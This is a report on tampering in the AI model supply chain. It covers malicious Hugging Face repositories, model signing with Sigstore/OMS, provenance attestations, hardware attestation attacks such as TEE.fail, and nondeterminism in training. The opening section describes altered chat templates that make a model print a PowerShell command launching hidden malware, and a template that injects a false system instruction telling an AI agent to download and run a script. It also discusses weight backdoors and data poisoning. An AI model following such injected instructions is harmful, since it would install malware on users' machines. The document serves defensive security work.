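One account, Mir2k, created 14 repositories on November 22. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected developers to release. The other two held "uncensored" models with a Windows program attached after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that the software that runs models never reads. The chat templates were harmless at first, but four days later the attacker replaced them with ones that told the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If the user pasted that line into a terminal,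 it extracted the hidden program from the model file and ran it. The program could steal browser passwords, take screenshots, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency.

The other account, timdedid, uploaded three identical copies of a small Qwen model. When a message contained the words "What is", their template inserted a false system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. The attack worked only if the user had given the agent permission to run commands. Malspark could not recover the final program, so its purpose is unknown outside the operation.

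The download count overstates the harm. People who downloaded the Mir2k models before November 26 received the hidden program but no instruction to run it, and later users still had to paste in the command. It is unknown how many did.

To a user, the timdedid models behave much like backdoored models, because an ordinary phrase triggers hidden instructions. But the attacker put the trigger in a readable template, not in the weights. Malspark's scanner can remove the malicious parts and rebuild the file with the same weights. It examines templates and any data after the weights, so it would miss a backdoor trained into the weights themselves. The count of five malicious repositories out of 3.27 million therefore covers one kind of attack, and is almost no help in estimating how many models on Hugging Face have backdoors in their weights.

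### Has anyone tampered with a frontier model?

The table arranges the main cases by the stage at which the attacker interfered.

| Stage | Case | Way in | What the attacker altered | How it came to light | What the attacker obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training jobs | ByteDance, June–July 2024 (alleged) | An intern's own access | Code of an internal training project | ByteDance dismissed the intern in August; rumours spread in October | Disruption |
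| Dependencies | torchtriton, December 2022 | A package with the same name on PyPI | A library used by PyTorch's experimental builds | PyTorch learned of it after about five days | Keys and files |
| Package build | Ultralytics, December 2024 | Commands hidden in a branch name | The official package | Users compared it with the source | Computing power for mining |
| Package build | LiteLLM, October 2026 | An exposed key, then stolen GitHub tokens | The source the release system used | LiteLLM noticed after about 80 minutes | Credentials |
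| Package upload | LiteLLM, March 2026 | A malicious security scanner | Two versions on PyPI | A bug crashed a researcher's machine | Credentials, including data linked to 2,488 corporate domains |
| Model release | Mir2k, November 2026 | The attacker's own account | Chat templates, plus a program hidden after the weights | Malspark's scan | Unknown |
| Model release | timdedid, November 2026 | The attacker's own account | Chat templates | Malspark's scan | Unknown |

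None of these cases shows anyone altering a frontier developer's weights, and none involves a swapped checkpoint, poisoned pretraining data or a malicious quantization tool. Researchers have shown how some of these attacks could work.

The lack of public reports is reassuring only to the extent that the public would hear about such an attack. Suppose a developer has a probability *q* of noticing tampering, and the public then has a probability *r* of finding out. If tampering has happened, the chance of hearing nothing is 1 − *qr*. If it has not, hearing nothing is close to certain. Hearing nothing therefore multiplies the odds that tampering has happened by about 1 − *qr*. To use invented numbers, if *r* is 50%, the odds fall by 45% when *q* is 90%, but by only 5% when *q* is 10%. A lack of reports is therefore better evidence against obvious sabotage, which a developer is more likely to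 notice, than against a well-hidden backdoor.

Both probabilities seem low for a careful attack. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024, but the story spread only in October, through rumours. A company that found a problem in a private model might have even less reason to announce it. A careful attack may also go unnoticed. The March attack on LiteLLM came to light quickly because of a bug, while the SolarWinds attackers went undetected for 14 months after their first dry run in Orion. Investigators also had something they could read in every package and model-file case above, which they would not have with altered weights.

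The best reason to think such attacks are rare is that the known attackers have mostly wanted money and have stolen credentials to get it. This fits Banerjee and Aarne's low ranking of ordinary criminals. It is much weaker evidence about governments, which could wait years before using a backdoor.

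## What does a signature on model weights prove?

The attackers who stole LiteLLM's publishing token in March 2026 could publish any file on PyPI under the company's name. If LiteLLM had signed its releases with a key the attackers didn't have, anyone who checked the signature would have rejected the malicious versions. Model developers can now protect weights this way. The OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source software security, released the first stable version of its signing tool in April 2025 and later published the format as a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

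### How a developer signs a model

A model is usually a directory of files. The weights are often split into several pieces, called shards, and next to them are a configuration file, a chat template and a tokenizer, which turns text into tokens. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describe the process:

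1. The signing tool hashes every file in the directory, for example with SHA-256, a standard function that produces a 256-bit hash.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists the path and hash of each file.
3. It signs the manifest, so one signature covers the whole model.
4. If the developer signs through Sigstore, an open-source signing service, Sigstore records the event in a public log.
5. The tool packages the manifest, the signature and whatever a user needs to check them into a small file called a Sigstore bundle, which the developer publishes alongside the model.
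6. After downloading the model, the user runs the tool in verification mode. It checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files again, and compares the results with the list.

If developers sign each file separately, users might end up with a mixture of validly signed files from different versions, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. A single signed manifest prevents this.

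### Long-lived keys and keyless signing

In conventional signing, the developer keeps a private key and users check signatures with the matching public key. Anyone who steals the private key can sign as the developer until somebody notices. The SolarWinds attackers didn't need to steal a key, because they inserted the backdoor before the company signed the update, though *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives SolarWinds as an example of key theft.

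Sigstore's alternative is "keyless" signing. The developer, or an automated training job, proves its identity through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate tied to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. It has usually expired by the time a user checks the signature, but an entry in Sigstore's log shows that the signing happened while the certificate was valid. The log is append-only, so a developer can also watch it for signatures that nobody at the company meant to make.

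The user has to tell the tool which identity to expect. Otherwise, a valid signature would mean very little, since anyone with a Google account can get one.

Keyless signing leaves no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker can take over the account or the training job. Keyless signing is probably still an improvement, because the attacker can sign only while that access lasts and each signature leaves a public record. A developer that doesn't want to reveal unreleased models in a public log can run a private copy of Sigstore or use ordinary keys.

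### One changed bit and one changed template

Suppose a developer signs a manifest that lists the hashes of three weight shards, a configuration file, a tokenizer and a chat template. If an attacker then flips one bit in the second shard, the signature on the manifest is still valid, but verification fails because the shard's hash no longer matches the one listed. Verification would also fail if the attacker changed a line of the chat template, but only because the manifest includes the template's hash.

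| What the attacker changes | Signature on the manifest | Hashes of the listed files | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Valid | All match | Succeeds |
| One bit in the second shard | Valid | One mismatch | Fails |
| Template, when the developer signed the whole directory | Valid | One mismatch | Fails |
| Template, when the developer signed only the weights | Valid | All match | Succeeds |
| One shard, with a new manifest signed by the attacker | Valid, but from the wrong identity | All match | Fails |

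Red Hat deleted the configuration file from a signed copy of Granite, an IBM model. The verification tool reported "Verification failed with error: Signature mismatch", without identifying the affected file. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, errors are more informative from version 1.1.0. Even a better message couldn't show how much the change matters. A flipped bit in one weight may have no noticeable effect, while one line in a template can make an AI agent download a malicious script, as in the timdedid models on Hugging Face.

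Signing only the weights is a realistic mistake. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other files that the developer had left unsigned. Signing every file and verifying the signatures when the model runs would have prevented the attack. But publishers on open model hubs rarely do this, because they expect people to want to edit templates and configuration files. GGUF files partly avoid the problem because one hash covers both the weights and the template.

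### How long hashing takes

The tool has to read every byte of the model, so hashing takes longer for larger models. Sigstore timed an early version of its tool on Falcon-7B, a 14-gigabyte model. On a machine with 48 virtual processors, signing took 12.2 seconds with one method and 2.1 seconds with another that hashed one-gigabyte pieces in parallel. On a machine with two virtual processors, both methods took about two minutes. Sigstore ran each test only once, so the figures are rough.

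*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) measured how long it takes to download and hash files of up to 140 gigabytes, about the size of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight. The largest took 37 minutes to download on the test machine, and hashing it during the download added less than 0.1%. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the machine had to read the whole file from disk again. Hashing time is therefore a poor reason to skip the check, at least for a program that hashes the model as it arrives. These figures exclude the time to check the signature itself, which doesn't depend on the model's size.

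### A swapped file, a hijacked account and an early implant

Successful verification shows that someone in control of a particular key or identity signed a list of hashes, and that the files match the list. It doesn't show that the training was free of tampering, or even that the signer examined the model. CoSAI recommends that developers also sign claims about how they trained a model, but a signature on such a claim only shows who made it.

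Signing works best against an intruder who swaps a file in storage after the developer has signed it. As Google (2023) put it, a tampered model will either fail verification or lead back to whoever signed it. But CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication, so it recommends signing at both points. The chip company NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, so that signature alone could not reveal an earlier swap.

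An intruder who controls the storage can also delete the signature, which works if the program that loads the model accepts unsigned files. Or they can substitute an older model that the same developer signed, perhaps one with a known weakness. Kliukovkin points out that the older model will pass a check of the signer's identity. To prevent this substitution, the user has to specify the exact hash they expect, or at least check the model's name and version as well as the signer.

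Someone who hijacks a publisher's account on a model hub can upload a model but can't sign it if signing requires a separate key or login. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a more convenient system that Google's model hub, Kaggle, has experimented with. The hub automatically signs each model during upload, using the identity of the uploader's Kaggle account. This would help users spot an impostor with a similar account name, but someone who had hijacked the real account would get a valid signature and a "signed" status. The October attack on LiteLLM likewise ended with a validly signed malicious release. Log monitoring might reveal an unplanned release, though possibly after thousands of people had downloaded it.

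A signature cannot reveal tampering that happened before signing. SolarWinds itself signed the update that contained the SUNBURST backdoor. If an intruder poisons the data, changes the training code or edits a checkpoint, the developer will hash and sign the compromised weights. The log will contain an ordinary entry with the right identity and the expected time. Google acknowledges this limit in its announcement of the signing tool, saying that users can trust a signed model only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. A signature would still help in the clean-up, because the developer could tell users exactly which hashes to avoid.

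### Signing checkpoints during training

Developers can catch some earlier tampering by signing each checkpoint as the run saves it and verifying it before the run resumes. Sigstore's developers hope to build signing into the ordinary save command of training frameworks, so engineers don't have to remember a separate step.

Frontier checkpoints are much larger than the models in the published tests. One machine would take about 25 minutes to hash a 10-terabyte checkpoint at nearly 7 gigabytes a second, the rate of the faster Falcon test. A hundred machines, each hashing its own part, would take about 15 seconds if storage could keep up. So hashing every checkpoint seems feasible for a large cluster, although nobody appears to have published a test at that scale.

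*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) speeds up hashing by doing it while the weights are still in the memory of a graphics processing unit (GPU). In the paper's tests, an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, the largest model tested, with 1.6 billion parameters. That was in addition to the 34 seconds needed to save the model. The Sentry program divides the weights into 8-kilobyte blocks, hashes each one, and then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one hash is left. This last hash is a *Merkle root*, which commits to all the blocks so that a verifier can later check any one of them against it. The GPU can process many blocks at once, and the fastest version of Sentry was 11 to 269 times as fast as the ordinary processor, depending on the model and the hash function.

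Hashing the weights in GPU memory also removes the gap between saving the file and hashing it, during which an intruder could alter it. But a malicious program inside the training job could still change the weights in memory just before Sentry hashes them. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the machine doing the signing is secure, an assumption that failed at SolarWinds.

Signed checkpoints can show that a run resumed from the same weights and optimizer state that it saved, but not that the training steps between two checkpoints were legitimate. Each signature should also cover the run's name and the step number, because otherwise an intruder could make the run resume from an older checkpoint with a valid signature. If any program on the cluster can sign checkpoints, an intruder there may be able to sign an altered one.

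### Checking weights on the servers that run them

Someone can also change a model on its way to the servers that answer users' requests. Many companies run these servers with Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across a cluster. They can require a valid signature on a program before it starts, but the model usually arrives in a separate download after that check. In KServe, a popular model-serving platform for Kubernetes, a helper program fetches the weights at startup and normally accepts whatever the storage service sends.

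Kliukovkin, a KServe contributor, has proposed that the helper compare the download with a reference hash, check its signature, or do both. In strict mode, the server would refuse to start if anything went wrong, including a missing signature. The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal in July 2026.

The helper would run only once, so it would miss a change made to the files after the check. If the main program crashed and restarted by itself, it would load the files without a new check. Sentry narrows this gap by verifying the weights after they reach GPU memory. But neither method would catch a malicious compiler.

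Customers of a private model can't run these checks themselves. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual's draft and not an adopted standard, proposes that the company sign every answer together with the hash of the model that produced it. The signature would show that a server with the right key sent the answer, but a dishonest or compromised server could name one model and run another. The draft therefore also calls for evidence from the server's hardware about which model is running.

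### Quantized and fine-tuned copies

People who run models on their own computers typically use quantized copies, often made by someone other than the original developer. Quantization, like fine-tuning, produces a new file with a new hash, so the developer's signature no longer covers it. CoSAI recommends that whoever makes a derived model sign it, extending the record back to the original. The new signature identifies who made the copy, but a dishonest maker can still sign a backdoored copy.

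To find out whether a quantized copy is faithful, someone else has to repeat the quantization and compare the hashes, as with a reproducible software build. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded all the information needed to repeat the quantization, and all of them omitted the build environment, such as the compiler and its floating-point settings.

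Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate files from four repositories that did disclose their other inputs. Using only the published information, they couldn't reproduce any of the files in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format. After supplying two missing details, they reproduced seven of their eight target quantized files on x86 processors, the usual type in PCs. The missing details were a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the model. They also found a setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Better records and a standard setting would therefore do much to make quantized models checkable.

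If an attacker designed the full-precision weights to behave badly after rounding, repeating the quantization can't reveal it, because an untampered quantizer will reproduce the bad model exactly and the hashes will match.

Checking a fine-tuned model is harder because repeating the process means repeating some of the training. If the fine-tuning was supposed to leave some layers unchanged, Sentry can compute a separate hash for each layer, and a verifier can compare the hashes of those layers with the signed original. This does not check the layers that fine-tuning changed.

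### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models, although IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental. On Hugging Face, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%). *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that Hugging Face did not expose the public keys needed to check such signatures independently. Both studies predate OMS and examined an older signing method, so they are a poor guide to how many models are signed now.

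Automatic checking is less common than signing. Kaggle's prototype verifies signatures itself, but NVIDIA and IBM tell users to install the signing tool and run a command. NVIDIA has users download its certificate from the same service as the model, so an attacker who controlled that service might be able to replace both. Saving the certificate in advance, or getting it from somewhere else, would be safer. The signing tool comes from PyPI, and NVIDIA recommends checking its hash.

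Kliukovkin reported in July 2026 that operators still had to set up verification themselves on the servers that run models. Red Hat supplies a Kubernetes add-on that does this verification, but only for programs an operator has marked for checking.

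## Can a model carry a verifiable record of how it was trained?

NVIDIA and IBM sign their finished models, which lets customers check who released a file but not how it was made. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* points out that even with the data and code, an auditor cannot be sure they produced a given set of weights, because repeating the training generally produces different weights. On model hubs, developers usually describe training in a model card, which they write by hand. A provenance attestation is stronger because the system that runs the training writes and signs it.

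### An attestation for a training job

In-toto, an open framework for supply chain security, already gives software companies a format for such a record. Its statements have a subject, which gives the name and hash of an artifact, and a predicate, which holds the claims about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what the claims about a build should contain and grades how far a customer can rely on them. At level 1, a build has a provenance record, but it may be easy to forge. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key where a build's own steps cannot reach it. Sigstore has a proof of concept that generates SLSA provenance for small image models trained on GitHub's or Google's hosted machines.

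The record of a training job needs more fields than the record of a build. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists claims about the data, code, software environment, settings, random seeds, hardware, logs and output. It has no separate entry for the starting checkpoint, which is one of the most important fields. The table adds that entry to an invented example, a post-training job for a model called Heron.

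| Field | Example entry | What a verifier could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Heron-chat weights, hash 8be0… | Someone swapped the model after training |
| Starting checkpoint | Heron-base, hash 41d7…, with the hash of its own attestation | Someone edited or swapped the checkpoint before this job |
| Dataset | Merkle root 5c1e… over 2 million conversations | The data differ from the approved version |
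| Training code | Revision e20b… of an internal repository | The job ran code that nobody reviewed |
| Container | Image hash d664…, which fixes the libraries | A library differs from the approved one |
| Hardware and drivers | GPU model, number of GPUs, driver version | The job ran on an unapproved system |
| Settings and random seeds | Step size, batch size, seed 7741 | Someone changed how the job trained or ordered the data |
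| Start and end | 3 March, 09:00, to 6 March, 14:20 | The job ran longer than its workload explains |
| Signer | The training platform | An engineer wrote the record by hand |

The platform has to compute these hashes from the files the job loads. If it copies them from the job's configuration file, an intruder can change the data without changing the recorded hashes. Someone also has to decide in advance which hashes are acceptable, because a hash alone doesn't show whether an unfamiliar container is safe to use.

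As at SLSA level 3, it matters who signs the attestation, because an engineer who can both run a job and sign its attestation can sign a description of a different job. Training jobs often have wide permissions on the cluster, so the platform has to keep the signing key away from the job as well as the engineer.

### Linking pretraining, post-training and quantization

A released model is the result of several jobs, and each attestation covers only one. Sharif proposes a chain in which each attestation contains the hash of the one before it. For Heron, the pretraining attestation would list 41d7… as its output. The post-training attestation would list 41d7… as its starting checkpoint and 8be0… as its output. The quantization attestation would list 8be0… as its source and c52a… as the file that users download. A user with c52a… could then check each link back to the pretraining data.

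Suppose the post-training attestation leaves out the starting checkpoint. After pretraining, an intruder replaces the checkpoint in storage with a backdoored one whose hash is 77f2…. The post-training job loads it, and the platform accurately records the data, code, settings and output. Every signature is valid, and the pretraining attestation is also accurate, but it describes a checkpoint that the post-training job didn't load. If the platform had also recorded the starting checkpoint's hash, anyone comparing 77f2… with 41d7…, the hash in the pretraining attestation, would have found the swap.

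The same gap can occur within pretraining. A run that stops and resumes 40 times loads 40 checkpoints, and a single attestation written at the end may not list any of them. The platform would need to record each resumption as a separate link.

The chain most often breaks at quantization today, because the quantizer's signature does not tie the new file to the original weights. Liu and Tsai found that the source weights and any calibration data were retrievable for 148 of their 198 repositories. But GGUF has no field for the build environment, so a publisher would have to record it elsewhere.

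Sharif's draft includes a quantization record, with a hash of the quantization tool and the error introduced in each layer. Liu and Tsai find this insufficient because a verifier on another type of computer can't learn from the hash how to build an equivalent tool, and a small, targeted edit can stay within the permitted error. The draft also doesn't require a record of the calibration data, which are statistics that some quantizers gather by running the model on sample text. Liu and Tsai could not reproduce these statistics exactly, so they recommend that the publisher supply the calibration file and include its hash in the record.

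### Proving that a document was or was not in the dataset

A developer that keeps its training data secret can still commit to it. In Sharif's scheme, the developer hashes each document, builds a Merkle tree from the hashes and signs its root. To prove later that the dataset contained a particular document, the developer reveals that document and the hashes needed to recompute the root from it. In Sharif's example of 15 million documents, the proof would take about 24 hashes, or 768 bytes, and would not reveal any other document.

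Meiklejohn and colleagues also want developers to be able to prove that a document was absent. One way is to sort the document hashes before building the tree. The developer can then reveal two neighbouring hashes and show that the missing document's hash would fall between them. This works only if someone has checked that the whole tree is sorted.

Such proofs match only exact text. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that a slight change of wording produces a different hash even if the meaning stays the same. A developer that trained on a copy of a novel with one comma removed could truthfully prove that the original was absent from the training data. The proofs are better suited to an investigator who already has an exact copy of a poisoned document.

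A commitment also describes only a dataset, so it can't rule out that the developer trained on extra data. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* lists this as an unsolved problem because current approaches can't efficiently tie claims about data to the resulting model. *ZKPROV* (2025) establishes that the right authorities approved a dataset by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. It relies on a separate system to prove that the training ran correctly.

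*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside the training job. At every update, it records a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after, then links the record to the previous one. It also reruns a random sample of updates to check them. A verifier can search the log for a piece of text. In tests that reran 1% of updates, the system almost always detected undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

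On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, recording every step this way made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. This low overhead is encouraging, but the test used two GPUs, and Liu and Sharma got their best results where the extra work could overlap with communication between chips. Frontier runs are far larger, so their overhead may differ.

### Systems that write and check the records

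Some developers will want a list of a model's components more than a proof of how it was trained. A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, and an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list to datasets, base models and training settings. Existing formats such as CycloneDX can hold an AIBOM, but it is only as reliable as the process that fills it in. For example, the tool ALOHA assembles AIBOMs from the descriptions on Hugging Face after the model is finished, so it cannot detect whether the uploader trained the model differently than described.

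Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a platform that does the training itself. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and settings, but cannot log in to the machine or supply code. A worker program then:

1. downloads the inputs and trains the model in an isolated container;
2. records the settings, the container image and the resources used;
3. hashes the inputs and outputs and signs an in-toto attestation that links them;
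4. writes and signs an AIBOM, which anyone with the platform's public key can check.

Generating the AIBOM took under 0.4 seconds on average, about 3% of a 13-second job and less than 0.2% of one lasting almost four minutes. The platform detected every unauthorized change that Vandendriessche and colleagues made to the stored files. These were small jobs on a single computer with a consumer graphics card, and larger files would take longer to hash, but the time needed for recording is clearly not the problem.

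AIBoMGen supports only classification and regression in TensorFlow, and its operators have to vet any new workflow before engineers can use it. Vandendriessche and colleagues accept these restrictions because a user who could run arbitrary code on the worker might falsify the record. Frontier developers change their training code constantly, sometimes while a job is running, so they would probably not accept such a platform for pretraining. It might suit later steps, such as quantization, where the same procedure runs many times.

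Tan and colleagues focus on what happens to the records afterwards. They propose a *promotion gate*, a check that every model, dataset or package must pass before it enters a trusted environment. The gate checks signatures and attestations, scans for malicious code, and then allows the item, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to examine. In their worked example, a team downloads a model from a public hub. The model is unsigned and its file format can run code when loaded, so the gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. If the organization also has a sandbox, it can load the model there and block it if it tries to contact an outside server.

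This would have stopped the swapped Heron checkpoint if the gate required a matching starting checkpoint for every job. Tan and colleagues have not yet reported measurements. They plan to count false alarms and policy exceptions, which is sensible because engineers under pressure tend to ask for exceptions. An administrator, or an intruder who steals an administrator's credentials, can also switch the gate off.

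*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype that combines records and checks in one system. A helper program alongside each stage of the pipeline hashes its inputs and outputs. Before a stage accepts an input, a verification service checks who signed it, whether its hash matches the approved one, and whether its history is complete. The attestations go into an append-only log. In preliminary tests, the prototype added less than 8% to training time. The tests involved fine-tuning BERT, a small language model from 2018, and a model that ranks search results. The prototype does not yet support distributed training, which every frontier run uses, and the paper lists this as future work.

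### Who vouches for the recorder?

If SolarWinds had generated provenance in 2020 on the server where SUNSPOT was running, the attestation could have listed the correct source revision, because the repository was clean and SUNSPOT swapped the file only during compilation. Customers would then have received a signed update with a signed but false account of its origin. A compromised recorder on a training cluster could produce a similarly false record by hashing the approved dataset while the job read a different one.

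AIBoMGen deals with this by requiring everyone to trust the platform. All its attestations depend on a single key pair, so an intruder who stole the private key could forge a training record for any model. The platform also scans its containers for vulnerabilities with Trivy, the scanner that attackers compromised in March 2026 to steal LiteLLM's publishing token. Nobody has reported an attack on AIBoMGen, but it too could be attacked through the software it depends on.

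Atlas moves some of this trust to hardware. It runs the pipeline in a *trusted execution environment*, a hardware-isolated area of a processor. The processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The software inside creates its own signing key, and the processor's signed report can cover that key too. A verifier can therefore check that a training attestation came from a particular program on a genuine chip. An administrator who controls the rest of the machine should be unable to alter the program's memory or use its key.

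This protects a good recorder from its surroundings, but it does not keep malicious code out of the recorded software. If the approved container includes a library with malicious loss code, the processor will still correctly report the container's hash. Atlas's protection covers the central processor, but most of the training happens on GPUs. Spoczynski and colleagues describe support for attesting GPUs as a weakness of current hardware. Some newer GPUs can produce their own signed reports and encrypt the traffic between themselves and the processor, and Sharif's draft has a field for such a report from an NVIDIA H100.

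Isolation adds little overhead on one processor. Spoczynski and colleagues cite earlier work that ran Llama 2 in Intel's isolated environments with an overhead below 10%. Isolation can slow training much more across several GPUs, because they exchange gradients at every step and have to encrypt whatever leaves the chip. Lee, Wang and colleagues measured this slowdown in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025). With four protected GPUs, a training step took about eight times as long on average as it did without protection, and more than 40 times as long in the worst case. NVIDIA says its later Blackwell chips encrypt the links between GPUs in hardware and run at nearly full speed. If that is also true across thousands of machines, the slowdown will no longer be a strong objection to isolation.

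Someone with physical access to a server can break the hardware protection that attestations rely on. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They put a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The processor encrypted the same data at the same address identically each time, so repeated patterns revealed secrets. On fully updated Intel machines, the researchers recovered the keys that sign attestations, which allowed them to forge reports. They also showed that an attacker could make AI work appear to run under NVIDIA's GPU protection when it did not. WireTap and Battering RAM, published a few weeks earlier, used similar devices on servers with an older type of memory. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against such physical attacks, and Atlas also excludes them.

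Attestation still helps a developer a lot in protecting its own cluster from a remote intruder, who cannot attach a device to the memory. It is much less useful to a regulator that wants proof from the developer, because the developer owns the machines and can attach such a device. If a verifier accepts reports from any genuine chip, an attacker could also buy one server, extract its key and forge reports about training that supposedly happened elsewhere. The verifier can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from a list of known machines.

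Liu and Sharma avoid special hardware by putting their recorder in an obfuscated program. They assume the trainer cannot forge, copy or modify this program without breaking the log. This seems weaker than relying on a chip, because the trainer can study the program for as long as it likes, and in 2004 cryptographers broke an early scheme of this type, which Liu and Sharma cite. They also describe a version that uses cryptographic proof instead of obfuscation, but chose obfuscation because it is faster.

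### Accurate records of poisoned data

Even an honest recorder on unbroken hardware can attest only to what happened. Sharif's format has an entry for poison screening, and in the example the screening flagged no documents. If the dataset nevertheless contained 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the entry would still be true. The Merkle root would cover the poisoned documents along with the rest, and every later attestation would link back to it correctly.

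Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that their platform would not detect valid but poisoned data, and Tan and colleagues say that their gate could miss subtle backdoors. Provenance is more useful for ordinary software because it leads to source code that an engineer can review, rather than to millions of training documents that nobody will read.

The record becomes much more useful once someone has found the poisoned documents. The developer can then look up which training runs included them and which later models started from the affected checkpoints. Without a record, the developer might have to suspect every model it had trained since the documents first appeared.

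## Why do two identical training runs produce different weights, and can this be prevented?

If someone reran Heron's post-training job with the same data, code, settings and random seeds as in its attestation, the new weights would probably have a different hash, even if nobody had tampered with either run. Most of the difference would come from rounding. This matters because SolarWinds' remedy of building twice and comparing the results works best when two untampered runs match exactly. An exact match requires *bitwise determinism*, which means that the same computation gives the same bits every time. Developers can now get this at a modest cost if they repeat a run on the same kind of chips, arranged in the same way. Changing the chips or their arrangement makes it harder and more expensive.

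### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point format, which works like scientific notation, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100 million, the numbers this format can represent are 8 apart, and the computer rounds anything in between.

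Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example that uses three numbers: *a* = 10⁻⁶, *b* = 10⁸ and *c* = −10⁸.

- (*a* + *b*) + *c* = 0, because *a* is far too small to move *b* to the next number, so *a* + *b* rounds to 10⁸.
- *a* + (*b* + *c*) = 10⁻⁶, because *b* and *c* cancel exactly before the computer adds *a*.

A less extreme example is 100,000,000 + 3 + 3. If the computer adds from left to right, it rounds each 3 away and gets 100,000,000. If it adds the 3s first, it rounds the exact sum, 100,000,006, to 100,000,008.

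Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, where each output is a sum of many products, often thousands. Developers also use shorter number formats to save time and memory, which makes the rounding coarser. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has only eight significant binary digits, and some newer chips can multiply 4-bit numbers. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that running a model on four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many of its predicted tokens with MXFP4, a 4-bit format, as with BF16.

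### What changes the order

A large GPU has more than a hundred processors, called streaming multiprocessors, that work at the same time. To compute a gradient quickly, each one calculates part of a sum and adds it to a shared total as soon as it finishes. These *atomic additions* cannot overwrite one another, but they happen in the order the processors finish, which varies slightly from run to run. Qiang and colleagues repeated the gradient calculation for attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, ten times on identical inputs. The largest differences averaged between 0.00024 and 0.00049, depending on the type of attention. When the additions were done in a fixed order, the results were identical.

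The order also depends on the *kernel*, the small program that carries out an operation on the GPU. NVIDIA's closed-source library cuBLAS has many kernels for multiplying matrices and picks one based on the matrices' size. Some kernels add up a long row of products in one go, while others split it into pieces and combine the results. Other software uses an autotuner, which times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, 2026) ran the same search on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The search picked the same version on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Even on a single GPU, repeating the search changed the choice for one of the nine, because the fastest versions were almost tied. According to Yang, Deng and colleagues (*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels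 with Tensor Core*, 2026), a driver update can have a similar effect because the driver sometimes translates a kernel into machine code when the program loads.

Frontier runs also divide their sums among many GPUs. One GPU might add eight numbers from left to right, while two GPUs add four each and then combine the totals, so the result can round differently. This happens in *tensor parallelism*, where several GPUs share the work of a single layer, and in *data parallelism*, where each GPU processes part of the batch and the program adds up their gradients. Putting whole layers on different GPUs does not affect the result because it leaves each sum intact, as Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*.

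Finally, different GPU models round differently. Modern GPUs multiply matrices in special circuits called tensor cores. NVIDIA does not document how these circuits round intermediate results, and researchers have found differences between generations. AMD's chips also differ from NVIDIA's. However, two chips of the same model normally agree. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical outputs from different physical cards when the GPU model, software, kernels and division of work were the same. That test covered running an AI model rather than training one, so it avoided the atomic additions common in gradient calculations.

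### How small differences grow

A rounding difference in one training step carries over to the next. Suppose that two runs have weights that differ by *δ*ₜ after *t* steps. For a simple training algorithm with step size *η*, the difference after the next step is approximately

*δ*ₜ₊₁ ≈ (1 − *ηH*) *δ*ₜ − *ηr*ₜ

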